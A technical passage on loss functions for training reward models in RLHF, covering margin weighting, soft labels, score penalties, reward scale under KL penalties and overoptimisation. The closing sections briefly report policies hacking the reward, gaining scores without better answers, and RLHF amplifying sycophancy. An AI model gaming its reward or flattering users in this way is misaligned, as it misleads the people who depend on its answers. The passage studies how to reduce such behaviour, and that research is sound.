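where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The training code treats w as a fixed number, so the model can't lower its loss by moving the hidden states apart. A pair with half the average distance counts twice as much, and one with ten times the average distance counts a tenth as much.

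With NormBT, the length of the score head's gradient becomes μ · σ(−Δ) and no longer depends on the distance. In the earlier invented example, the correctly ranked pair had the larger gradient, but NormBT makes the misranked pair's gradient 13 times as large as the other. Distance still affects how much one step raises the margin. With the hidden states held fixed, the increase is now proportional to the distance instead of the squared distance.

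Xie and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and tested it on RewardBench. In both the target margin and the multiplier, m was the difference between the two responses' ratings.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| Target margin | 95.81 | 37.50 | 78.65 | 72.98 | 71.23 |
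| Multiplier | 96.09 | 38.38 | 77.57 | 78.09 | 72.53 |
| Label smoothing | 93.85 | 37.72 | 75.95 | 72.28 | 69.95 |
| NormBT | 95.81 | 39.80 | 77.97 | 80.71 | 73.57 |

Nearly all of NormBT's gain was in Reasoning, where the hidden states were closest together. In the other three combinations of model and dataset, Reasoning also improved, by 3.3 to 7.6 points, and the average rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points. Among the pairs on which NormBT and the plain model disagreed, Xie and colleagues found that NormBT's advantage was clearest at small distances, as the theory predicts.

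NormBT is also the only one of these methods whose inventors retrained it with several random seeds. Over five seeds on 40,000 pairs, the average rose from 68.15 to 69.62, a gain of 1.46 with a standard error of 0.61, and Reasoning rose by 5.16 with a standard error of 2.13. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The team also tested alternatives on the Gemma model:

| Variant | Average |
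|---|---|
| NormBT | 73.57 |
| Cosine similarity instead of distance | 71.88 |
| Distance between averages over all tokens | 69.68 |
| No running average | 67.78 |
| Plain loss, hidden states normalised before the head | 72.25 |
| Plain loss, gradients clipped at 5.0 | 72.69 |

The first two alternatives support the theory, because only the distance between the last tokens' hidden states appears in the head's gradient. The sharp drop without the running average μ is harder to interpret. Removing μ divides each pair's loss by its raw distance, so if a typical distance is 20, the gradients become about 20 times smaller. The team used SGD, so this has the same effect as cutting the learning rate by that factor. Unless the team retuned the learning rate for this variant, the drop may reflect slow training rather than a need for the running average.

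Xie and colleagues also combined NormBT with the other losses. This raised the average score to 72.30 for the target margin, 73.36 for the multiplier and 73.46 for label smoothing, but none of the combinations beat NormBT alone. Adding a target margin to NormBT, which corrects for distance, still lowered the average by more than a point, so distance doesn't explain the target margin's poor result.

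In a best-of-N test on 1,000 held-out prompts, reward models trained with NormBT selected responses with higher gold scores than those trained with any other loss tested, for N up to about 400. Adding NormBT to each of the other losses also improved the selections, most of all with label smoothing. The gold reward model had been fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback, the source of the training pairs, so it may share some of that dataset's labelling errors.

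### Changing the pairs instead of the loss

Sampling some pairs more often has much the same effect as using a multiplier. Wang and colleagues describe their multiplier this way, since m = 3 has the same average effect as including a pair three times. Dropping a pair is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

Their multiplier model scored 93.7 on RewardBench when they filtered out the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar grades were far apart, and 92.7 when they kept those pairs. When they also averaged all the grades instead of the three closest, it scored 92.3. These pairs are hard in the sense that people disagree about them, so the results are evidence against giving them more weight. But filtering out contested pairs and outlying grades also removes disagreement that would keep the margins smaller, so it could improve accuracy while worsening calibration.

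Fang and colleagues use their reward model to score unlabelled pairs, keep those it orders confidently, with a large score gap and a large m, and train on them as if people had labelled them. For the least certain pairs, a language model rewrites the rejected response to make it clearly worse. Starting from 2,250 labelled pairs, four rounds raised accuracy from 58.8% to 62.1%. Starting from 4,800, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds but fell back to 61.3% after four. Easy pairs helped most when labels were scarce, and repeated rounds probably reinforced the model's own mistakes.

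### Why the results for margins disagree

The table shows how a target margin affects RewardBench scores. For the Llama model trained with the plain loss, Xie and colleagues report an average of 75.24, but the four category scores average 74.70, which the table uses.

| Study and model | Source of m | Plain loss | Target margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 70B | Human grades | 91.5 | 91.5 | 0.0 |
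| Wang and colleagues, helpfulness model | Human grades | 92.7 | 93.0 | +0.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Rating differences | 72.25 | 71.23 | −1.0 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3B | Rating differences | 74.70 | 74.15 | −0.6 |
| Li and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Constant of 1 | 64.5 | 66.1 | +1.6 |
| Li and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Optimal transport | 64.5 | 73.2 | +8.7 |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen 7B | GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.2 | +0.8 |
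| Fang and colleagues, Qwen 7B | Language-model losses | 87.4 | 90.5 | +3.1 |

Xie and colleagues attribute their negative results to noisy margin labels, but label quality can't be the whole explanation. The carefully filtered human grades of Wang and colleagues brought almost no gain, while a constant margin, which carries no information about the pair, gained 1.6 points. Noise may still be part of the explanation, since ratings from several datasets may well be inconsistent, and it also fits the gains from quality labels in role-play.

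The choice of benchmark explains even less. If margins suited one kind of question, the same categories should improve each time. But the margin in the first row raised Safety by 4.1 points and lowered Reasoning by 3.1, while the constant margin in the fifth row lowered Safety by 3.1 and raised Reasoning by 7.9.

Differences in tuning fit the pattern best. Xie and colleagues searched extensively for the best learning rate under the plain loss, Wang and colleagues tried three rates for every loss, and both found that margins helped little or not at all. The largest gain, APLOT's, is over a plain-loss baseline that Li and colleagues copied from an earlier paper. That baseline scored 64.5 with 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, whereas Xie and colleagues averaged 68.15 with the plain loss, the same language model and the same number of pairs. This gap of 3.7 points is larger than every gain in the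 table except APLOT's. The two baselines differ in more than tuning, however, because only a small set of added weights was trained for the copied one, while Xie and colleagues trained the whole model.

A margin would also help an undertrained model by raising the gradient weights. With m = 3, a new pair's weight starts at 0.95 instead of 0.50 and stays high for longer, which acts somewhat like a higher learning rate or more training. A developer who has already tuned those settings has less to gain. Shuffling the margins randomly among the pairs and retraining could separate this effect from the information in m. Any gain that remained would come from postponing saturation, and a longer run with the plain loss might achieve the same.

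## Soft labels and penalties that stop the margin growing

Target margins and pair weights change how fast the reward margin grows, but with a hard label the margin never stops growing. Other methods make it stop at a finite value, either by softening the label so that the target probability is below 1 or by penalizing large scores.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the hard label of 1 with 1 − ε, where the developer chooses a small error rate ε. The slope of the loss becomes σ(Δ) − (1 − ε), so the margin settles at

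Δ = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The soft-label loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 4.60 for ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.1, the loss has a slope of +0.093 at a margin of 5, so gradient descent narrows the margin. This slope is about 14 times as large as that of the plain loss, which would widen the margin.

If each pair has one vote, label smoothing moves every pair towards the same margin, however clear the preference. With ε = 0.1, the model's predicted probability moves towards 90% both on a pair that people would split 75–25 and on one that they would split 99–1. If the data already contain the dissenting votes, smoothing counts the disagreement twice. The average label for the 75–25 pair falls from 0.75 to 0.70, and its margin settles at 0.85 instead of 1.10.

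Smoothing lowered the RewardBench average in Xie and colleagues' comparison, and it also lowered scores in DPO. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it on MT-bench, a set of 160 conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The model scored 7.40 with plain DPO and 7.12 with smoothing at ε = 0.1 or 0.2. Neither result measures calibration, which smoothing should improve most directly.

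### Allowing for random answers

The constant-error model in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* looks similar to label smoothing but behaves differently. With a 10% chance of a random answer, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is

P = 0.9 · σ(Δ) + 0.05

Label smoothing changes only the label, while the constant-error model keeps the hard label and changes the predicted probability. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up. A negative value means that the loss pushes the margin down.

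| Margin Δ | Plain loss | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Constant-error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 0.107 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.053 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.093 | 0.0063 |

For correctly ordered pairs, the constant-error model is nearly identical to the plain loss. With a hard label, it always pushes the margin up, so there is still no finite margin that minimizes the loss. As the margin grows, the loss approaches 0.05 instead of zero.

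The difference is in pairs that the model confidently ranks against their label. At a margin of −5, the weight falls from 0.993 to 0.107, because a random answer is now the more likely explanation for the label. In the earlier batch with five mislabelled pairs out of 100 and margins of ±5, the mislabelled pairs' share of the summed weight falls from 89% to 47%. The drawback is that a correctly labelled pair gets the same low weight when the model confidently ranks it the wrong way, so the model learns slowly from its most serious mistakes.

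### Soft labels from ratings

Instead of applying the same ε everywhere, a developer can give each pair its own soft label. Kim and colleagues compute it from a difference in ratings. If the preferred response is rated m points higher, the label is

p = σ(γm)

where γ is a constant that the developer tunes. The margin then settles at exactly γm. With γ = 0.5, a gap of one rating point gives a label of 62% and a resting margin of 0.5, while a gap of nine points gives 98.9% and a margin of 4.5. The ratings determine how the margins compare with one another, and γ sets the reward scale.

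These labels have the form of probabilities, but a label of 0.82 means only that the ratings differ by three points. It doesn't necessarily mean that 82% of people would agree. Kim and colleagues tuned γ for validation accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores, so their procedure doesn't fit γ to the share of people who agree.

They trained Gemma reward models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated every response from 1 to 10, and tested them on RewardBench with an extra category from older preference datasets.

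| Category | 7B, hard labels | 7B, soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 96.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 74.4 | 77.8 |
| Reasoning | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| Older datasets | 60.3 | 64.8 |
| Average | 73.3 | 74.6 |

The 2-billion-parameter model improved from 63.6 to 65.7, and its Reasoning score rose by 4.5 points instead of falling by 6.1. In best-of-N sampling, soft labels did slightly worse than hard labels at N = 16 for both model sizes. At N = 256 they did better, by 0.12 points on MT-bench for the small model and 0.04 for the large one. This fits the idea that hard labels inflate a few scores, because a larger N gives more chances to pick an inflated response, but the differences are small.

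In DPO, the benefit of soft labels depended on the data. With the 7B model, they raised the MT-bench score from 7.40 to 7.53 on UltraFeedback and from 6.49 to 7.23 on SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers with users' votes. DPO with hard labels on SHP had left the model below the 6.84 it scored before training. Dropping the SHP pairs with narrow vote gaps recovered most of the gain, reaching 7.08, so hard labels on pairs of answers that differed little probably caused much of the problem.

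The 0.13 gain on UltraFeedback is less certain. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with no difference in rating, where a hard label is arbitrary, DPO's score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. It is hard to see why removing arbitrary labels would lower the score that much. If most of that 0.47 drop is noise, the smaller gain could be noise too.

Soft labels also halved the 7B DPO model's calibration error on the older preference datasets, from 0.198 to 0.097, while accuracy there rose from 58.3% to 67.7%. Being right 9.4 percentage points more often at the same confidence can reduce calibration error by about that amount, so the improvement may come more from better ranking than from narrower margins. However, soft labels did keep the margins smaller. In the third epoch, the hard-label model's margins on validation pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell, while the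 soft-label model's margins stayed moderate and its score rose.

A later comparison by Afsharrad and colleagues is less favourable. They gave the four preference strengths fixed labels of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, which correspond to resting margins from 0.62 to 2.94. They trained three language models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table gives each method's average over the six RewardBench results.

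| Method | Average over six runs | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 69.4–80.7 |
| Target margin | 75.4 | 70.7–80.2 |
| Multiplier | 76.8 | 73.0–80.0 |
| Ordinal regression | 78.5 | 74.9–84.3 |

Of the first three methods, soft labels ranked the most pairs correctly in two of the six runs and the fewest in the other four, but their score differences better reflected the strength of preference. The researchers fitted thresholds to the finished Llama models trained on HelpSteer2 and predicted the grades of 448 new pairs. The soft-label model came within two grades on 78% of them, compared with 60% for the target margin and 44% for the multiplier.

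### Several votes and ties

The soft label with the clearest meaning is the share of annotators who chose a response. With few annotators, though, the vote is often unanimous, which gives a hard label. If each annotator has a 75% chance of preferring one response, three independent votes all agree 44% of the time. A standard correction adds one imaginary vote for each response. Three unanimous votes then give a label of four out of five, which puts the resting point at a margin of 1.39, and ten give eleven out of twelve, which puts it at 2.40. The resting point therefore rises with the number of unanimous votes, which it doesn't do under label smoothing.

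Annotators can also supply a downward push directly by declaring a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter θ ≥ 1 that controls how common ties are. With Δ as the first response's score minus the second's, its probabilities are

P(first wins) = σ(Δ − ln θ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · σ(Δ − ln θ) · σ(−Δ − ln θ)

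The loss for a win is the target-margin loss with m = ln θ, so it still has no finite minimum for a pair with a clear winner. The loss for a tie is lowest at Δ = 0. With θ = 3, the tie loss has a slope of +0.98 at Δ = 5, close to the limit of 1 for a dissenting vote under the plain loss.

Most datasets force annotators to pick one response. Liu and colleagues assume that people who see a tie pick at random, and they calculate the effect on a plain Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data. For θ = 3 and a true margin of 2, the first response wins 71% of the time, loses 4% and ties 25%. Splitting the ties evenly gives it 83% of the forced choices, so the model learns a margin of 1.61. Liu and colleagues call this shrinkage a bias and correct it with an adjustment that acts like a target margin. But 1.61 is the calibrated margin for forced choices, and a wider one would overstate how often people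 pick the first response when they must choose. In their tests, the model with ties did better on ties labelled by language models, but they had no human-labelled set to test.

### Labels that the model revises

Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which softens labels without ratings or extra votes. After each epoch, the training code moves every label part of the way towards the probability the reward model currently predicts.

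A simple calculation shows where this ends. Suppose a pair's margin starts at zero and its label y starts at 1. In small steps, the margin grows at the rate η·(y − σ(Δ)), while the label falls at the rate β·(y − σ(Δ)). The two rates keep a constant ratio, so y = 1 − (β/η)·Δ throughout. Both stop changing when the label equals the prediction, which happens at

σ(−Δ) = (β/η) · Δ

If β = η, the margin settles at 0.40. For a pair with n votes, the margin moves n times as fast, and β/η becomes β/(nη). In the earlier three-option example, the gap between the options with 1,000 comparisons would end within 0.01 of its true value of 1, while an isolated gap based on one vote would stop at 0.40 instead of growing without limit. The votes therefore largely determine the margins of heavily compared pairs but have little effect on those of rare ones, as Zhu and colleagues intended.

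The resting point depends on how quickly the labels move relative to the scores. It reflects how often a pair was compared but not how clear the preference is, so a lone vote on an obvious pair is discounted as heavily as one on a contested pair. The revision can also entrench errors, because if the model misranks a difficult but correctly labelled pair, the label drifts towards the model's mistake. Zhu and colleagues report better results than plain training in simulated and neural-network experiments. In a one-epoch run, however, the method has no effect, because the model never trains on the revised labels.

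### Penalties on large scores

A penalty leaves the labels alone. The simplest is an L2 penalty, which adds λ(r_w² + r_l²) to each pair's loss. For a given margin, the penalty is smallest when the scores are +Δ/2 and −Δ/2, where it equals λΔ²/2. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

σ(−Δ) = λΔ

This is the equation for iterative data smoothing with λ in place of β/η. The margin settles at 5.25 for λ = 0.001, 3.36 for λ = 0.01 and 1.63 for λ = 0.1. The penalty also fixes the reward offset, because adding a constant to both scores now raises the loss.

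A barrier penalty changes little over most of the score range and rises steeply near a limit. The InternLM2 Technical Report adds −log(25 − r²) to the loss for each score r, which goes to infinity as the score approaches 5 or −5. With a weight of 0.02, the margin of a pair with a hard label settles at about 5.2, so the barrier prevents extreme scores but still allows a confidence of 99.4%.

Other methods replace the logistic loss. The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), has a constant gradient until the margin Δ reaches m and zero gradient after that, so saturation is abrupt and complete. A squared loss, (Δ − c)², pulls the margin towards c from both sides. It is sensitive to wrong labels because its gradient keeps growing with the error. For c = 3, a mislabelled pair with a margin of −5 has a slope of −16, whereas the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size. Identity preference optimisation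 (IPO), a relative of DPO, uses a squared loss. In Kim and colleagues' only test of it, IPO scored 6.50 on MT-bench, below both DPO and the model before preference training.

The next table shows the margin each method converges to. The plain loss gives the calibrated margins when the data contain every vote.

| Method | One hard label | Votes split 75–25 | Votes split 99–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | none | 1.10 | 4.60 |
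| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 2.11 |
| Constant-error model, 10% | none | 1.25 | none |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.01 | 3.36 | 1.04 | 3.14 |
| Hinge loss, m = 3 | 3 or more | 3 | 3 |
| Squared loss, c = 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 2.94 |

The L2 penalty barely affects the contested pair but keeps the clear one well below its calibrated margin. The hinge loss does not account for the size of the majority, so a 51–49 pair would also settle at a margin of 3.

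With one hard label per pair, any uniform method that caps the margin correctly for ambiguous pairs caps it too low for clear ones. Smoothing with ε = 0.25 gives a 75–25 pair its calibrated margin of 1.10, but it gives the same margin to a pair on which 99% of people agree. This can damage the ranking as well as the calibration. Suppose some pairs differ only in tone, with a true margin of 1.1, and others only in correctness, with a true margin of 4.6. If the cap brings both margins to 1.10 and the model adds up the two qualities, a polite wrong answer gets the same reward as a blunt correct one.

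A developer can avoid a uniform cap by also training on ratings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains a Bradley-Terry score and a set of rating predictions on the same hidden states. The rating predictions have finite targets, so hidden states that grow without limit would make them inaccurate. This may indirectly restrain the Bradley-Terry score, though it doesn't cap it. The paper reports less reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better answers.

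### A prior on the preference probability

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use probability theory to derive a margin at which growth stops. Their reward model takes N example comparisons as input, then outputs a utility and a confidence score for each response in a new pair. Together these define a Beta distribution over the possible values of the preference probability, with mean μ = σ(u_w − u_l) and a concentration τ that measures confidence in that mean. The loss rewards a high probability for the recorded choice and penalises the Beta distribution's KL divergence from a uniform distribution, with weight λ/N.

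They prove that this loss has a single minimum with a finite margin. With a uniform prior, the best mean is

μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

so the utility margin settles at ln(1 + N/λ). This is the rule of adding one imaginary vote for each response, with N/λ playing the part of the number of unanimous real votes.

| Examples N | Margin for λ = 1 | Margin for λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.40 |
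| 16 | 2.83 | 5.08 |

The penalty becomes very steep near certainty. At μ = 0.99 and τ = 3, it pushes the margin down with a strength of about 33 times its weight, and this strength grows in proportion to 1/(1 − μ). By contrast, the downward push from label smoothing never exceeds ε.

The formula depends on the number of examples but not on the pair. For a fixed N and λ, it gives the same cap as label smoothing, so an obvious preference and a marginal one have the same ideal margin. A model with modest margins can still rank responses wrongly, and a policy can exploit the wrong ranking, so Hong, Tang and Wang go too far when they conclude that the finite optimum is guaranteed to prevent over-optimisation. In their main results, the model does adapt to the examples, and its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples grew.

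### Penalising the thresholds

The ordinal models of Afsharrad and colleagues use graded labels. The probability of a middle grade is the area under a logistic density between two learned thresholds. That area is largest when the score difference is halfway between the thresholds, so the score differences of "slightly better" pairs settle in the middle of one interval and those of "better" pairs settle in the middle of the next.

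Because scores and thresholds can still grow together, Afsharrad and colleagues add λ‖ζ‖², a penalty on the squared thresholds ζ. They state that this guarantees a finite optimum. For the strongest grade, however, the interval has no upper end. If ζ_K is the highest threshold, the loss for that grade is

−log σ(Δ − ζ_K)

This is the target-margin loss with a learned m, and it keeps falling as Δ grows. The penalty on the thresholds stops this growth only indirectly. If the features that separate "much better" pairs also affect milder pairs, increasing Δ for the "much better" pairs would push the milder pairs out of their intervals. This does not limit Δ for a pair whose features affect no other pairs.

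The learned thresholds have a practical advantage over fixed labels because they tolerate some errors in the grades. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every grade by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 on clean data. Randomising grades did more damage, but the model still matched its clean result when a quarter of the grades were random.

### Centring the rewards

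Eisenstein and colleagues penalize the squared sum of a pair's scores, which sets the offset of the scores but does not constrain the margin. The *TRL documentation* lists this penalty as an option in Hugging Face's widely used training library. *BaseReward* (2025), a project on reward models for images and text, tested penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its final recipe.

Hong and colleagues proposed a related penalty in 2025 in order to limit extreme scores, and they call it batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). For a batch of |B| pairs, let r̄ be the average of all 2|B| scores. The penalty is the square of that average:

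L_BSR = r̄²

Each score contributes 1/(2|B|) to the average, so the gradient for any single score r is

∂L_BSR/∂r = r̄ / |B|

The gradient of the BSR penalty is the same for every score in the batch, so it moves the preferred and rejected scores equally and leaves the margin unchanged. If every pair has scores of +Δ/2 and −Δ/2, the average is zero and so is the penalty, however large Δ is. BSR is an even looser constraint than centring each pair, because one prompt's scores can all be high if another's are low.

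The gradient printed in the paper, r/|B|, doesn't match the penalty's definition because it uses the individual score instead of the average. It would be the gradient of an L2 penalty, the mean of the squared scores. The paper says the penalty pulls back outliers in proportion to their size, which is true of the printed gradient but not of the penalty as defined. If the training code uses the printed gradient, the method caps the margin at about 5.8 for λ = 0.001 and 3.9 for λ = 0.01.

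### What the penalty improved

Hong and colleagues tested BSR with λ = 0.001 on the UltraFeedback models described earlier, which learned from ArmoRM's labels. They used four validation sets: new responses to the training prompts, new prompts, responses from four language models absent from the training data, and new prompts with responses from those four models. For the last three sets, they report Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs the model orders as ArmoRM does minus the share it orders the other way.

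They also compared BSR with the hinge loss and with a normalised loss, which divides the margin by √(r_w² + r_l²) before applying the logistic function.

| Model and loss | Familiar (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, plain | 84.8% | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
| Llama 3B, hinge | 84.6% | 0.683 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3B, normalised | 81.6% | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
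| Llama 3B, BSR | 84.9% | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| Qwen 3B, plain | 85.0% | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Qwen 3B, hinge | 84.9% | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Qwen 3B, normalised | 82.7% | 0.661 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| Qwen 3B, BSR | 85.4% | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |

BSR was ahead on all four sets for both models. The largest rise in τ in the table, 0.024, means that the model orders another 1.2% of the pairs correctly. The gains on unfamiliar data were smaller, between 0.001 and 0.014, in the models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

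The normalised loss performs poorly because the model reaches the highest possible probability only when the two scores in a pair are equal and opposite. The ratio cannot exceed √2, so that probability is 80%. To reach it in every pair, a response of middling quality would need a positive score when it wins and a negative one when it loses, but it has only one score. This loss does not fix the reward scale either, since multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the ratio unchanged.

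The hinge loss doesn't favor margins wider than m, yet it helped the Llama models only slightly and hurt the Qwen ones. If BSR's penalty works as defined, it doesn't limit the margin, but BSR still did better than two methods that do. Its gain is therefore weak evidence that wide margins were the problem.

The offset is another possible explanation. The score head in these models has no constant term, so an offset can arise only from a component that most hidden states share. When that component is large, making a response's hidden state longer changes its score. If scores centre on −8, for instance, making a hidden state 3% longer without changing its direction lowers the score by 0.24, enough to reverse a close pair. The same change has no systematic effect if scores centre on zero. Hong and colleagues found that BSR made these lengths more uniform across familiar and unfamiliar data. This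 would explain why the gains were mostly on unfamiliar data, but it is still a conjecture. One could test it by removing the shared component from a plain model's score head after training.

A larger test used Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the Skywork preference data with three strengths of the penalty. The baseline, λ = 0, is the model Skywork released. RM-Bench varies the style of the responses, giving the more elaborate style to the wrong answer in hard pairs and to the right answer in easy pairs.

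| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs, lowered it on easy ones, and left the total unchanged. Hong and colleagues' interpretation is that the model detects subtle differences better, but the results fit a weaker preference for elaborate style more closely. Better detection should also have raised accuracy on normal pairs, where the styles match, and accuracy there fell slightly. Weakening the style preference can still be useful, since Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on hard pairs is the best predictor of how well a policy turns out.

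### Training a policy on the penalised scores

Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several responses to each prompt (two here) and scores each by how far its reward exceeds the others'. In the first experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models for five epochs, using a KL coefficient of 0.05. They evaluated the policy during training with ArmoRM, the gold reward model.

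Both policies kept raising the reward they were trained on. The plain model's policy levelled off in gold score in the second half of training, while the BSR policy's gold score continued to rise. The plain model's policy also moved a long way from its starting point before its reward improved much, whereas the BSR policy's reward rose more steadily as the KL divergence grew.

Training rewards rose from about 1 to 3 under the plain reward model and from about −0.75 to 1 under BSR. The offset differs but the range is nearly the same, as expected from a penalty that constrains only the average. The change in offset can't have helped the policy directly, because RLOO subtracts one response's reward from the other's and any constant cancels. The benefit must therefore have come from changes in how the reward model compares responses.

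The second experiment used the 8-billion-parameter reward models to train another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. GPT-4 then judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, using a win rate that corrects for response length.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with BSR, λ = 0.001 | 1,337 | 9.02% |

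The paper describes this as a 7% gain in win rate, but that figure is relative. The absolute difference is 0.61 percentage points, less than the sampling error of about one point expected with the benchmark's 805 prompts. Length fell by about 40%, which is much too large a drop to be chance and matches the weaker preference for elaborate answers on RM-Bench. Part of the drop may still come from other differences between the reward models, since Skywork trained the plain one with its own recipe.

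## How the reward scale changes the policy update

The policy learns from the score r, not from the probability σ(Δ). Widening a pair's margin from 5 to 10 lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by less than 0.007, but it doubles the difference in reward between the two responses. Saturation of the loss therefore does not limit the reward difference, and an overconfident margin carries over in full to the policy update unless the policy's training algorithm shrinks it.

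### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy. RLHF typically maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence. The best policy has a closed form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read as a Bayesian update: the reference policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Define f(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) and let Z be the sum of f(y) over all responses. Then r(y) = β·log(f(y)/π_ref(y)), and the two terms of J combine into

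J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ f/Z)

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals f/Z and negative otherwise, so the optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Adding a constant to every reward multiplies f and Z by the same factor, so the constant cancels. But multiplying every reward by c changes the exponent to c·r/β, which has the same effect as dividing β by c. If the gaps between a reward model's scores triple, the optimal policy is the one the original scores would give with a third of the KL penalty.

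If the policy can produce only two responses, and both are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy gives the better one a probability of σ(gap/β).

| Reward gap | β = 4.55 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 56% | 75% | 99.998% |
| 5 | 75% | 99.3% | effectively 100% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the reward model's preference probability. The better response gets 75% probability with the calibrated reward gap of 1.10 and 99.3% with the overconfident gap of 5. Raising β to 4.55 would bring the overconfident case back to 75%. At β = 0.1, even the calibrated gap leaves the worse response with almost no probability, so calibration alone does not prevent sharpening.

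Small values of β are normal, partly because the penalty adds up over the tokens of a response. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely, the log-ratio is 19, which would subtract 19 points of reward at β = 1. Hong and colleagues used β = 0.05, and a 2025 experiment described below used 0.005. At 0.005, a reward gap of 0.0055 is enough for 75%. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so only the order of the scores matters.

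Real policies stop well short of these optima, and their quality also depends on the path training takes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies a procedure that periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. After k rounds, its optimum is the same as that of a single run with β/k. In experiments, the two procedures reached similar reward-model scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The equivalence between scale and β applies to the optimum, so it can't be used to predict how good the policy will be during training.

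### Overoptimisation

A larger reward scale at the same β pushes the policy harder towards high scores. That helps until the policy reaches responses that the reward model overrates. The score can then keep rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured reward with a gold reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward in that study first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and later declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and selection among finished responses. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

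An imperfect reward model can also produce other curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists several, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. The outcome depends on which responses the errors favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works this out for flattery, which becomes more common under stronger optimisation if it is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring responses.

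A uniform error in the reward scale doesn't change the curve of gold reward against KL divergence. Doubling both the scores and β gives the same optimal policy, so rewards r and 2r produce the same set of policies as β varies. The scale only determines where on the curve a given β puts the policy. Comparing two reward models at one fixed β can therefore make a difference in scale look like a difference in quality. Comparing them at equal KL divergence avoids this problem. Unequal scale errors can change the curve, because they change which responses the policy favours at a given divergence.

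Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they looked for the N at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest gold reward. They also reweighted the responses by exp(r/β), which approximates the KL-regularised optimum without training a policy.

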